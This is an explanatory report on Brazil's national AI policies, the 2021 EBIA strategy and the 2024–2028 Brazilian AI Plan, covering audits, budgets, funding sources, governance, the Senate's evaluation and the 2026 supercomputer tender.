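# Brazil's national AI strategies: EBIA (2021) and the Brazilian AI Plan 2024–2028

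## What was the 2021 strategy, and why was it judged weak?

A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for artificial intelligence and how it plans to reach them. Most cover research funding, worker training, the use of AI in public services, and ethical or legal rules. Canada and China published theirs in 2017, and many other countries followed. Brazil published its first, the Brazilian AI Strategy or EBIA (Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial), in April 2021. Its second, the Brazilian AI Plan for 2024–2028 or PBIA, followed in July 2024 with about R$23 billion in planned funding. Neither is a law, but a separate bill to regulate AI, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and then went to the Chamber of Deputies.

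Both strategies come from the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI), which funds research and supports technology companies. It does not run schools, hospitals or police forces, which answer to other ministries and to the states and cities. This matters for EBIA because a good part of it is about education and policing.

EBIA's legal form is a portaria, a ministerial order that ranks below acts of Congress and presidential decrees. A minister can issue or change one alone, without a vote. The minister can use it to organise the ministry's own work, but not to create a budget, command another ministry or impose new duties on companies. The minister, Marcos Pontes, issued EBIA as Portaria 4.617 on 6 April 2021. Three months later, MCTI (2021) replaced the entire text of the strategy, set out in the annex, with Portaria 4.979 of 13 July.

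### How the ministry made EBIA, and what is in it

Work on the strategy started in 2019, and MCTI's *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2021) describes three steps. Through a cooperation project with UNESCO, the ministry hired consultants to study the likely social and economic effects of AI, and it sent academics a questionnaire on subjects ranging from health care to attracting companies that do research to Brazil. It compared policies in Brazil and abroad. It ran an online public consultation from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020, which drew about 1,000 contributions.

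Thirteen months then passed before publication, partly because of the pandemic and a reshuffle of ministries. In 2020 the government split communications off from the science ministry, and several officials who had been drafting EBIA moved to the new Ministry of Communications. As a result, auditors at the TCU (Tribunal de Contas da União), the federal court that reviews public spending and policy for Congress, had trouble getting information about the strategy.

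The finished text has six objectives:

- contribute to ethical principles for developing and using AI responsibly;
- promote sustained investment in AI research and development;
- remove barriers to AI innovation;
- train professionals for the field;
- stimulate Brazilian AI innovation in an international setting;
- promote cooperation between government, companies and research centres.

EBIA pursues these objectives through nine thematic axes. Three are "transversal", meaning that they apply across all the others: legislation, regulation and ethical use; AI governance; and international aspects. The six "vertical" axes are education for a digital future; workforce and training; research, innovation and entrepreneurship; use in the productive sectors; use in government; and public security. Brazil had endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and EBIA's approach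 to ethics draws on them. The axes contain 73 "strategic actions", which are the closest EBIA comes to commitments.

Some of the strategy's 73 actions are worded so loosely that it would be hard to show the ministry had failed to carry them out. The Comitê de Governança da EBIA's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), a progress report, reproduces most of them. Action 25 is "Estimular diálogo social com participação multissetorial" (stimulate social dialogue with participation from several sectors), and Action 19 is "Facilitar o acesso aos dados abertos do governo" (facilitate access to the government's open data). At least eleven of the actions open with the verb *estimular*.

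Action 58 is a rare exception because it set a target that anyone could check. It called for AI in "no mínimo, 12 serviços públicos federais até 2022" (at least twelve federal public services by 2022). But the target came from the government's digital strategy, which a presidential decree had already put in force in 2020.

### What the critics found missing

Critics began objecting to EBIA within weeks. Nunes (2021) collected the early objections in *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante, mas já chega precisando*, a report for the business magazine *Época Negócios*. Fabro Steibel, director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio (ITS Rio), told Nunes that the text lacked deadlines, priorities and investments, and that nobody could tell from it where to put resources. He concluded that it was not a strategy. He compared it with Germany's 2018 strategy, which came with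 €3 billion over five years, and with a Brazilian plan for the "internet of things" (connected devices), which the same ministry had drawn up with the national development bank BNDES. He considered that plan a proper strategy, although the government had yet to carry it out in full.

The fullest legal commentary of that year is *Tendências nacionais e internacionais em Estratégias de Inteligência Artificial*, by the technology lawyer Eduardo Magrani (2021), which compares EBIA with the European Union's proposed AI Act and Brazil's earlier digital policies. Magrani objected to how little EBIA contained rather than to anything in particular it said. He found no targets, concrete action plans, indicators of success, deadlines or periodic review, and no governing bodies, division of responsibility between institutions or account of funding. He also accused the ministry of ignoring suggestions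 that organisations had sent to the consultation.

Other countries' strategies are a fairer comparison for EBIA than the EU's AI Act, which was a draft law. Cipriano (2022), a graduation paper at the University of Brasília, makes that comparison. One of the foreign strategies it covers included €5 billion and a goal of spending 3.5% of GDP on research and development. Chile's included training measures that were already under way and due to be completed by 2030. EBIA had no budget or deadlines for its actions and didn't name who would carry them out. A student paper is weaker evidence than an audit, but anyone can confirm this finding by reading EBIA's 73 actions.

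In *Exame comparativo das estratégias nacionais de inteligência artificial de Argentina, Brasil, Chile*, a paper from the government's economic research institute Ipea, Chiarini and Silveira (2022) compared Brazil's strategy with those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia and South Korea. They examined the consistency of each country's diagnosis of its key problems. The diagnosis comes before budgets and dates because a target is of little use if it addresses the wrong problem.

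### The audit court's survey

The most detailed examination came from the TCU, in a ruling of 25 May 2022 (Acórdão 1139/2022). The court had set out to survey AI across the federal government. It sent a questionnaire to 293 organisations, and 28% of the 263 that replied said they used some kind of AI. Aroldo Cedraz, the member of the court in charge of the case, had the auditors assess the planned national AI strategy as well, and the ministry published EBIA while they were at work. Their standard framework for judging public policies has seven blocks, from diagnosing the problem to evaluating the results. Because EBIA was so new, the auditors applied only the first four, which concern design and governance, and could not judge whether the strategy was working.

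There were five findings.

**Objectives.** The auditors applied the "SMART" test, which requires an objective to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. EBIA's six objectives met only the relevance criterion. The auditors wrote that the objectives were closer to guidelines in practice. EBIA also did not link its 73 actions to the objectives, so it was hard to check whether the actions fitted them.

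The auditors found that EBIA had no baseline, indicators or targets, and that few of its actions had a clear quantity or a final year. The ministry could have used figures already in EBIA as baselines, such as Brazil's rank of 66th in the 2019 Global Innovation Index or its 224 postgraduate programmes in digital technologies in 2016. The auditors showed how little change was needed by rewriting one action, "Institute technology training programmes for teachers", as three distance-learning programmes, in statistics, data science and AI, for at least 2,000 teachers by 2023.

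Public policies in Brazil are supposed to include a model of how resources lead to activities, activities to products, and products to results, but EBIA had none. The ministry also had no explicit method for identifying the problems, so the auditors could not tell whether it had gathered the right data.

**Governance.** The strategy did not settle who decides, who coordinates and who carries out the work. The ministry replied that internal rules would deal with this.

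The ministry gave the same reply about monitoring. The auditors added that EBIA had no end date and that Germany had updated its strategy after two years.

The governance finding was partly out of date by the time the court voted. EBIA's new governance committee had set up nine subcommittees in July 2021, one for each axis, and it approved its internal rules on 30 September, the month the auditors finished. Magrani's complaint about missing governing bodies, published that November, has the same weakness. Both criticisms were right about the text of the strategy, but the bodies already existed.

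The other four findings stood, but the court made no recommendations on them because its rules forbid recommendations in this type of survey. It sent the findings to MCTI and to committees in both houses of Congress, and ordered that the case continue as a monitoring process covering, among other things, the implementation of EBIA.

### What can be said for EBIA

The best defence is that the critics were asking for a different kind of document. MCTI gave EBIA the role of guiding the state's actions, and wrote that its objectives could later be broken down into specific ones. On that reading the missing budget is no defect, since a portaria could not have supplied one anyway. Fabio Rua of IBM took this line in Nunes's report. The strategy was late and could have been better structured, he said, but it had what it needed to have, and it was a beginning. (He also called Brazil the only country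 in Latin America with such a strategy, which was wrong. The TCU's own survey lists a Mexican one from 2018.)

This defence addresses the criticism about money, but it is much weaker on the missing indicators. The ministry wrote in the same opening pages that EBIA should be constantly monitored, evaluated and adjusted, and nobody can evaluate a policy that has no baseline or measure of success.

Specifics were promised for later, but the governance committee's progress report consists mostly of plans: initiatives that each subcommittee proposed, possible indicators, and related projects that other bodies were already running. The report is dated December 2022, but it covers events only up to December 2021 and ends with a list of priorities for 2022. The committee met four times in 2021. The governance subcommittee chose to start with an AI observatory, which would track how companies, schools,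 courts and government use the technology. For public security, the indicator is the percentage of each initiative completed. In the section on government use, several indicators still have "XX" where the number should be.

The same section contains a proposal to reword action 58 so that the government would "stimulate the adoption" of AI products and services in the federal administration. This would remove the reference to twelve services and the deadline, which made action 58 one of the very few actions that an outsider could check.

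According to the report, the nine lead coordinators were mostly industry associations, research bodies and civil society groups, and none was a ministry. The software companies' association ABES led on legislation and ethics, and the watchdog Transparência Brasil led on public security, with the Ministry of Justice as its deputy. Involving outside groups has merits, but an industry association cannot make a federal department adopt anything.

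The most tangible result that EBIA's defenders can point to is a set of applied AI research centres, which numbered ten by 2025. It is doubtful how much credit EBIA deserves for them. The strategy itself lists the creation of AI centres among projects the ministry had been developing "over recent years", so the work began before the strategy existed. A 2022 MCTI slide presentation, also titled *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, lists EBIA and the centres as two of four separate "structuring actions" for AI, alongside a programme called IA² and an innovation network.

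The Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), a well-known centre in São Paulo, opened in October 2020, six months before EBIA, so it was not a result of the strategy. It is a partnership between IBM, the University of São Paulo and the state research foundation Fapesp, with funding secured for ten years. It works on health, the environment, farming, the future of work and Portuguese-language processing.

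### The revision, and the plan that overtook it

Work under EBIA continued slowly after a new government took office in January 2023. That September, the subcommittee for research and innovation produced a *Relatório de Atividades* (2023). One of its subjects is a workshop on action 47, which calls for defining priority areas for AI investment. Those priorities were still under discussion two and a half years after EBIA was published.

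In 2023 and 2024 the Centre for Strategic Studies and Management (CGEE), a study centre that works closely with MCTI, took on a revision of the whole strategy. It had already tried to supply the missing indicators. For the governance committee's progress report, CGEE searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and counted 17,800 AI records from Brazilian institutions since 2013, with the University of São Paulo in the lead at 2,466. The results mostly showed how rough such measures are. The report puts the peak year, 2018, at "more than 1,400" publications, but ten years at that rate would yield about 14,000, fewer than the 17,800 counted. The committee described the data as incomplete and presented them only to illustrate the method.

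Researchers who had contributed to the revision then proposed a more general method for identifying the most important indicators for monitoring a national AI strategy. They aimed to establish good practice for assessing performance, which would address the gap that the TCU had described two years earlier. The work was sensible but came too late for EBIA, because the government had already presented a different document by the time the researchers wrote it up.

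That document was the PBIA. MCTI's *Ata de Reunião*, the minutes of a science council meeting on 23 July 2024, records the minister, Luciana Santos, presenting the latest version of the proposal after workshops and bilateral meetings. The plan had its own five axes in place of EBIA's nine, and it had a budget. When the Senado Federal evaluated Brazil's AI policy in 2025, it still examined EBIA alongside the PBIA and described EBIA as the document that provides guidance.

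## What does the 2024 plan pay for, and where would R$23 billion come from?

The PBIA began on 7 March 2024, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the national science and technology council (CCT), which brings together ministers, scientists, universities and industry, to write an AI plan. He wanted a "genuinely Guarani" policy, named after one of Brazil's indigenous peoples, that the government could carry out, according to Jornal da Chapada's *Lula lança Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2024).

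The work took about four months and led to a proposal, the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024). The proposal reports that the organisers held six workshops with 300 participants and more than 30 separate meetings with institutions. Council members sent in 38 documents with over 300 suggestions.

On 23 July the members discussed a draft with 62 "structuring actions", the plan's term for its long-term measures. A planning ministry official asked for a realistic account of the actions, their goals and their budgets, according to the minutes of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024). By 29 July the list was down to 54, and eight more actions were on a separate list because they still had no budget source. Lula received the plan the next day at the opening of the national science conference, as MundoCoop reported.

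The final text took almost another year to appear. IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the AI institute at the national scientific computing laboratory, called it "recently published" on 16 June 2025.

### What changed in the final text, and what force it has

MCTI and CGEE's *AI for the Good of All* (2025) has the same five axes, 54 structuring actions and R$23.03 billion total as the 2024 proposal. The main change is that the final text drops the target, cost and source of money that the proposal gave for nearly every action. It lists a "challenge" and "expected impacts" for each action instead. According to one chapter, every structuring action will have a measurable goal with a deadline, but the annex that describes the actions contains none. The final text also omits the breakdown of funding sources.

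So anyone who wants to know what an action costs, or what it should achieve, has to go back to the July 2024 slides. The ministry does the same. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a slide deck that MCTI director Valadares gave to the Senate, still used the 2024 targets.

The plan has a weaker legal form than EBIA, which is at least a ministerial order. MCTI and CGEE call their publication a "reference document" and say they will update its annexes regularly. They cite an order that set up the drafting group and a decree that created the supervising committee, but no act that approves the plan itself. Jornal da Chapada had expected Lula to sign a decree with policy guidelines at the launch. The Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) lists EBIA, the data protection law and the data protection agency, ANPD, as the main legal basis of Brazil's AI policy, but not the PBIA.

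The plan does not itself require any ministry, fund or bank to spend money. Its funding depends on the budget that Congress passes each year, the annual investment plan of the science fund FNDCT, and the lending decisions of public banks.

### What is in the plan

The plan funds two kinds of action. Immediate-impact actions are small projects that should show results within about a year, mostly with existing tools. Structuring actions, which receive 98% of the money, are meant to build up equipment, skills and companies over a longer period.

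| Part of the plan | Actions | Planned, 2024–28 | Share | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-impact actions | 27 | R$435 million | 2% | Corporate chatbots, R$92.5 million |
| Axis 1: infrastructure and AI development | 13 | R$5.79 billion | 25% | Supercomputer, R$1.8 billion |
| Axis 2: training | 8 | R$1.15 billion | 5% | Technology residencies in companies, R$250 million |
| Axis 3: public services | 19 | R$1.76 billion | 8% | Sovereign cloud, R$1 billion |
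| Axis 4: business innovation | 9 | R$13.79 billion | 60% | AI for industrial policy (Action 48), R$9.1 billion |
| Axis 5: regulation and governance | 5 | R$103 million | 0.4% | Algorithmic transparency centre, R$40 million |

Seven of the immediate-impact actions are for SUS, the public health system. The largest, at R$60 million, would help doctors diagnose strokes, pneumonia and several cancers, starting with five pilot hospitals in the first year and reaching 20 in the second. The agriculture ministry would spend R$85 million on a chatbot that advises 1.5 million farmers. Ten of the 27 actions were ongoing projects that Finep, the federal innovation agency, already supported. One of them, a R$92.5 million loan for corporate chatbots already in commercial use, is the most expensive of the 27.

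Official slides give different counts of these actions. The 2024 proposal had 31, and the ministry was still using that number in August 2025. The final text has 27 because it leaves out four internal projects of Caixa, a state-owned bank, including a coding assistant for the bank's programmers. The stated total of R$435 million still includes about R$126 million for those four projects. At 2024 prices, the remaining 27 actions add up to R$309 million.

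There are also two versions of the grand total. In an August 2025 deck with the same title as his Senate slides, Valadares gave R$23.23 billion, because he put the public services axis at R$1.96 billion instead of R$1.76 billion. The funding chart a page later still showed R$23.03 billion. The higher figure looks like a revision of that axis and not a typing error, because his slide on public services has 13 actions where the plan has 19. The plan's final text has R$23.03 billion, which is the figure to use until the ministry publishes an updated plan.

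For infrastructure, the council's 2024 targets were new machines for five regional supercomputing centres within two years, and Brazilian AI accelerator chips within two years of starting work with foreign partners. Under the training axis, companies would take on 20,000 technology residents a year, 5,000 of them to learn AI development. Under public services, the government would train 115,000 federal employees, a fifth of the workforce, by 2026 for R$7.5 million, about R$65 each. The small regulation axis covers guides to responsible AI, an observatory, a research centre on transparency and two networks of experts.

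### Four actions up close

**The supercomputer** (Action 1) has the plan's best-known goal. The council proposed spending R$1.8 billion over five years to upgrade Santos Dumont, the machine at the national scientific computing laboratory, until it ranked among the five most powerful on the TOP500 list, a world ranking of supercomputers. Anyone can check the result, but it also depends on other countries, since the same money buys a lower rank each year that they build bigger machines. Five years from July 2024 also runs into 2029, after the plan ends. The final text keeps the top-five ambition but drops the deadline.

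**Portuguese-language models** (Action 9) would receive R$1.1 billion from grants, loans and private companies. The money would pay for collecting and cleaning Brazilian data and for training large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The 2024 target was a "robust" model for Portuguese within 12 months. The council set no test for robustness, so almost any working model could meet the target.

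**The sovereign cloud** (Action 27) is a set of data centres and services that only public bodies or state-owned companies would manage. The target was to move the government's classified data there by 2027. The proposal assigns the whole R$1 billion to Serpro and Dataprev, two state-owned technology companies. But in the funding chart, all state-owned companies together contribute R$0.43 billion, so part of the billion must come under another heading, which the proposal does not identify.

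**Action 48** is the largest, at R$9.1 billion, or about 40% of the plan. It would direct money from two existing programmes, Plano Mais Produção and Mais Inovação, towards AI projects in industry to support the "missions" of Nova Indústria Brasil, the industrial policy the government launched in 2024. The target was to finance at least 500 projects by 2028, or about R$18 million each. All the money would come from the development bank BNDES and FNDCT loans.

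### Loans, grants and budget money

Credit makes up R$12.72 billion of the plan, or 55%. FNDCT grants come to R$5.57 billion (24%) and the annual federal budget to R$2.90 billion (13%). Private companies would put in R$1.06 billion, state-owned companies R$0.43 billion and other sources R$0.36 billion.

Finep manages the FNDCT, the federal fund for science and technology. It uses the fund to give grants, mainly to universities and laboratories but also to some companies, and to lend to companies that want to innovate. BNDES mostly lends, for factories, infrastructure and other long-term investment.

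A grant is ordinary spending. If Finep gives a university R$10 million for computers, the state does not get the money back. If it lends a company R$10 million, the company repays it with interest, and the cost to the state is the interest subsidy plus any loans that go bad. If the rate is two percentage points below what the state pays to borrow, the subsidy is R$200,000 in the first year and shrinks as the company repays. Lending R$12.72 billion therefore costs the public far less than giving the same amount in grants, but the public also gets less in return.

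Lending also depends on demand. The government can set aside R$9.1 billion for industrial AI (Action 48), but it can lend the money only if companies apply, qualify and decide that the debt is worth it. Companies also choose the projects. Action 48 and the data centre line (Action 41, R$2.3 billion) make up about 90% of the plan's credit, so most of that credit depends on whether manufacturers and data centre builders want to borrow.

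The published plan gives no figure for how much of the R$23 billion is new, but there are good reasons to think that much of it is not. Action 48 relies on programmes that already existed. *Brasil Moderno* (2026), a policy paper, puts Plano Mais Produção at R$713 billion up to the end of 2026, so R$9.1 billion would be little more than 1% of it. A bank could reach the target partly by counting loans it would have made anyway, as long as the projects used AI.

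Grants and budget money together come to R$8.47 billion, or 37% of the total. That sum is the better measure of what the federal government planned to spend, although some of it also went to projects already running.

The difference matters for international comparisons. The 2024 proposal includes a list of public AI investment abroad, with Germany at R$29 billion over seven years. Brazil's R$23 billion over five years works out at R$4.6 billion a year, slightly more than Germany's R$4.1 billion. Without the credit, Brazil's figure falls to about R$2.1 billion a year. (The list does not break down the foreign totals, so some of those may include loans as well.)

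### Which actions had grant money by April 2025

By April 2025, the FNDCT's planners had earmarked R$5.78 billion in grants, slightly more than the 2024 estimate, for 28 of the 54 structuring actions. Nine actions were to get no grants, and 17 were under review.

The 28 actions include all 13 infrastructure actions, which account for R$3.98 billion, over two-thirds of the grants. The supercomputer alone takes R$1.8 billion. In 2024 the council had expected the oil company Petrobras and the São Paulo research foundation Fapesp to share that cost, but the 2025 allocation would cover all of it from grants. The Portuguese-language models had R$500 million in grants, less than half of their planned R$1.1 billion.

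The nine actions with no grant add up to R$12.27 billion from other sources. Nearly all of it is for Action 48 and the data centres, which were always going to be funded by loans. Among the others, the ordinary budget would fund undergraduate places in AI, and Sebrae, the small-business support service, would pay for a small-business programme.

The 17 actions under review, which include the sovereign cloud, are all in the public services axis and account for R$1.64 billion of its R$1.76 billion. Only two actions in that axis had grants. Calls for companies to develop AI tools for government had R$100 million, and a system for predicting extreme weather had R$15 million.

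Even the earmarked grants must still be released through the FNDCT's investment plan each year. The fund created a new AI programme, IA Brasil, and placed some actions in older programmes for research infrastructure, talent and climate. In August 2025, Valadares listed several actions that could start only after the fund approved that year's plan.

The R$2.90 billion from the annual budget was even less certain. A note on the 2024 funding chart describes it as a projection, "pending confirmation" in each year's budget. The Senado Federal later could not find a public table showing which budget lines belonged to the AI policy, with the amounts authorised and spent each year. Without one, Congress cannot easily tell whether it has funded the plan.

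### Who runs it

The 2024 proposal had three levels of management: a high council, an executive committee and thematic chambers, with seats for ministries, business, academia and civil society. At the July meeting, two council members argued against creating more bodies when the CCT already existed.

The final text has a simpler arrangement, which puts the plan under the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation (CIT Digital), created by Decree 12.308/2024. The committee consists of federal officials and is consultative, so it advises the president but cannot order a ministry to carry out an action.

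A working group under this committee monitors the plan, proposes changes and draws up an annual work plan. CIT Digital set up the group with Resolution 2/2025, and MCTI coordinates it. The group must also report on progress once a year to CIT Digital's executive committee and to the CCT.

Valadares listed 15 members, including the finance, education and justice ministries, Finep and BNDES. The list does not include the health ministry, although that ministry is responsible for seven of the immediate-impact actions. It also excludes companies, universities and civil society groups, which can follow the work only through the CCT. The 2024 proposal promised regular published reports, but Valadares described a duty to submit a report to two official bodies.

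### What the plan repairs in EBIA

On paper, the PBIA answers several of the complaints about EBIA: it has a budget, a five-year term and a group required to monitor it. In the presentation *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial*, CGEE director Penna (2025) also counts the smaller number of axes as an improvement and calls the new plan more concrete. The Senado Federal partly agreed. It found a first attempt to connect money to activities and activities to results, which federal auditors had found lacking in EBIA.

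But the senators' evaluation also found that the PBIA, like EBIA, lacked quantified targets, deadlines and a baseline. The evaluation's rapporteur, Marcos Pontes, had issued EBIA as minister, so he was criticising his own strategy as well as his successor's. The finding is fair to the final text but much less so to the 2024 proposal. For Embrapii, which funds industrial research, the proposal set a target with the baseline, figure and deadline the auditors had asked for: raising the number of units qualified for AI projects from 15 to 35 by 2026. For the same action, the final text refers only to "greater capacity to develop AI solutions for strategic challenges".

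## What had the plan delivered by late 2026?

In early November 2026, more than two years after the plan's launch, its best-known purchase, a new AI supercomputer, still had no supplier. The government had announced the machine in August, and the foundation buying it had suspended the tender in October. Some smaller parts of the plan were further along.

Most of what the government presented under the PBIA in 2026 was still at the announcement stage. Before anyone could use a project, a fund had to agree to pay for it, an agency had to invite bids, and a supplier had to sign a contract and receive the money in instalments.

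### The ministry's count, and the money

The working group that monitors the plan presented a progress dashboard in December 2025. According to MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025), 25 of the 54 structuring actions had delivered results by November and another 15 had begun. That leaves 14 that had not started sixteen months into the plan.

This would be a good pace for a five-year plan, but the count is a weak measure. The participating agencies supply the information themselves. MCTI's two examples of completed work are the upgrade of Santos Dumont, the supercomputer at the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC), and a call for proposals for National Institutes of Science and Technology. Both count as completed, but the upgrade gives researchers a better machine now, while the call only invites them to apply for money, and any findings will come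 years later. The R$9.1 billion action on industrial AI also counts the same as a R$7.5 million training course.

It is harder to establish how much the state has spent. The FNDCT, the science fund behind most of the grants, reports quarterly on its budget and payments, and FNDCT (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025. MCTI (2026) is a management report for 2025. Both cover budgets much wider than AI, and readers cannot work out the plan's share without the budget table, which the Senado Federal could not find in December 2025. The senators also found no public dashboard connecting payments to targets.

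MCTI said the working group would receive a report on the plan's first year in January 2026, though the group is not required to report to the public.

The loans are harder still to follow, because somebody has to decide which of them count as AI.

### The Senate's evaluation

The Senate's rules require its standing committees to evaluate public policies in their areas. In 2025 the science committee chose AI and treated EBIA and the PBIA as two parts of one national policy. The rapporteur, Marcos Pontes, had issued EBIA as minister. The committee applied nine criteria adapted from a Senate evaluation guide. It relied on official documents and that year's public hearings, so it could judge the policy's design much better than its results.

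It found eight criteria partially met and one, risk management, insufficiently met.

| Criterion | What the senators credited | What they found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and objectives | Clear general goals | Quantified targets with dates, a baseline, a comparison of alternatives |
| Monitoring | A place for it in the design | Key indicators and a calendar for measuring them |
| Institutional basis | EBIA, the data protection law and its agency | An AI law, a formal division of responsibilities |
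| Participation | Hearings and councils | A procedure for turning public input into targets |
| Capacity and resources | Strong university research | Enough AI specialists in government, a map of where infrastructure will go |
| Budget | Signs of links to existing programmes | A public table of amounts authorised and spent |
| Coordination | Committees and working groups | Clear powers to settle conflicts between ministries |
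| Risk management | Awareness of ethical and operational risks | A method for handling risks, stress tests, contingency plans |
| Accountability | A stated commitment to transparency | Regular progress reports, a body answerable for results, sanctions |

Eight of the nine verdicts are identical, so they don't help a reader tell the serious problems from the minor ones. "Partially met" also looks generous for accountability, since the senators found no regular reports and no one clearly responsible for results. The verdict on risk is the most useful of the nine. The plan funds software to help hospital doctors diagnose strokes and cancers, and the senators found no sign of a contingency plan for critical failures.

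Pontes judged EBIA, his own strategy, more favourably on the applied AI research centres. The evaluation counts them among the strategy's most tangible results, although it also dates them to 2020, the year before EBIA.

The finding on targets fits the plan's final text but not the 2024 proposal. By late 2026, some of the proposal's deadlines had arrived, including those for training federal employees and for a Portuguese-language model. A useful progress report would compare the targets that were due with the results.

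The evaluation closes with six recommendations to the president, in a form of suggestion that does not bind him:

- a public panel of AI indicators, broken down by region, theme and population group;
- funding over several years for the AI research centres, tied to goals for their impact;
- AI training at federal institutes and state universities, with priority for the North, Northeast and Centre-West;
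- a permanent body to coordinate the policy across ministries;
- further rules on auditing algorithms and assessing their impact;
- incentives, within industrial policy, for companies whose AI products meet ethical and technical standards.

The ministry's new dashboard partly addresses the first of these, although tracking whether an action has started is much easier than measuring its effects by region or population group. The fourth overlaps with the role of CIT Digital, which already supervises the plan but can only advise. The senators warned that coordination without formal powers tends to stay consultative, so another advisory committee would not solve the problem.

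### The package of 20 August 2026

Lula presented the next large set of projects on 20 August 2026 in the northeastern state of Rio Grande do Norte, about six weeks before the first round of the presidential election. In a Reuters report, Ayres described two computing projects and several smaller ones.

| Project | Announced sum | Stage reached | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer in Macaíba, Rio Grande do Norte | About R$1 billion | Funding agreed, tender suspended in October | End of 2027 |
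| Computing centre in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and iFlytek | R$1.3 billion | Partnership announced | July 2027 |
| Chip development with Spain | Not given | Partnership announced | Not given |
| Brazilian cloud service | Not given | Plans announced | Not given |
| Centre for algorithmic transparency | Not given | Plans announced | Not given |

The Brazilian partner of Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips, and iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, is RNP, the national network that connects universities and research centres. Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026) places the equipment in the state of Rio de Janeiro and lists Portuguese-language models among the project's aims. The cooperation agreement is due to begin in July 2027, three years after the council set its 12-month target for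 such a model.

The chip partnership uses RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Anyone can design a chip around it without paying a licence fee, but Brazil would still need engineers, design software and a factory, probably abroad, to make the chips. The plan sets a two-year target for Brazilian AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation in AI, counted from the start of such a partnership.

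The government wants to partner with private companies on the cloud, but the plan said only public bodies or state-owned companies would manage its "sovereign cloud" (Action 27). Either the government has changed its approach to that project, or it is planning two public clouds.

The 2024 proposal already included the transparency centre, which the Federal University of Minas Gerais is to run. Two years later, the government still described the centre as a future project.

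News outlets gave three different totals for the package. Ayres's R$2.3 billion is the easiest to check because it adds R$1.3 billion for the Chinese partnership to about R$1 billion for the supercomputer. Lusa (2026) gave R$2.2 billion. The difference is probably due to rounding, because the supercomputer tender's exact value of R$959 million brings the total to R$2.26 billion.

The highest figure, R$2.5 billion, comes from Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA* (2026). But the two amounts the article lists, R$1 billion for the supercomputer and "more than" R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chips, add up to just over R$2.3 billion. The remaining R$200 million or so may be for one of the smaller projects.

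All three figures are for planned spending. Ayres reported that the money would come from the FNDCT in phases.

### From the top five to the top ten

By August 2026 the government had dropped the plan's proposal to spend R$1.8 billion turning Santos Dumont into one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported on 12 August that Lula would instead buy two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese. The announcement on 20 August largely matched this report, with the Rio centre as the Chinese part of the project.

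The other machine will go to a science park linked to the federal university of Rio Grande do Norte, in Macaíba, outside the state capital, Vilela (2026) reported for the state news agency in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. LNCC remains in charge of the technical side, although the machine will not be beside Santos Dumont in Petrópolis, near Rio. The state had campaigned to host it, and a ministry team had visited Macaíba to assess the bid, according to the Instituto Santos Dumont, a research institute in the town. Ayres said the state was chosen for its energy potential.

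The government now expects this computer to be among the ten most powerful in the world for AI. Lusa put its planned capacity at 7,200 petaflops, where one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. That figure is not comparable with the goal in the 2024 proposal, which used the TOP500 list. TOP500 ranks machines on the high-precision arithmetic needed for scientific simulations. AI systems mostly use lower-precision arithmetic, which the same chip can do much faster.

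The fastest machine on the November 2025 TOP500 list reached about 1,800 petaflops. Brazil could not buy four times that speed for R$959 million (about US$185 million), so the figure of 7,200 petaflops almost certainly refers to lower-precision arithmetic.

The new goal is lower and harder to check. Anyone can look up the TOP500, but a top ten for AI depends on which machines are counted, and many of the largest belong to companies that do not enter them in public rankings. The two projects together would also cost more than the plan had set aside for a single top-five computer.

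### The tender

The buyer is FACC, a foundation that supports LNCC's work. Its agreement for R$960 million in FNDCT funding runs until August 2030. No other large part of the August package had got further, but the agreement is between public funders and FACC and does not include a supplier.

FACC postponed the opening of bids from 8 October 2026 to 4 November. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, noted that the new date fell after the presidential runoff of 25 October. He found no evidence of an electoral motive but saw a risk for bidders, because the contract includes five years of support and Lula's opponent, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, had not made clear in his programme what he would do with the purchase.

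The election removed most of that risk. Lula won with 51.79% of the valid votes to Flavio Bolsonaro's 48.21%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026), and his new term begins on 5 January 2027. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reported that Bolsonaro rejected the result and asked for it to be annulled.

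Four days after the vote, FACC suspended the tender anyway. Queiroz (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, that FACC had cancelled the November session and ordered a consolidation of the technical specifications. It had not yet set a new date.

The tender documents contained inconsistencies and unclear rules that needed fixing. FACC had originally given technical quality 70% of the score and price 30%. A correction then cut price to 10% and gave 20% to production in Brazil, but formulas in the original notice still gave price 30%, and the correction did not clearly explain how a bidder's production certificate would be converted into points. The terms of reference required a performance guarantee of at least 10% of the contract, while the draft contract required 5%, a difference of about R$48 million. Bidders could take up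 to 520 days to deliver but lost points after 360, and the rules for the days in between were unclear.

The tender's terms and officials' comments about it also raise doubts about competition. FACC put everything into a single lot and barred consortia, which makes one company responsible but excludes groups that would need to combine their skills. Officials told Ayres, on condition of anonymity, that they expected the American chipmaker Nvidia to win, and the science minister said much the same to the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* before anyone had bid.

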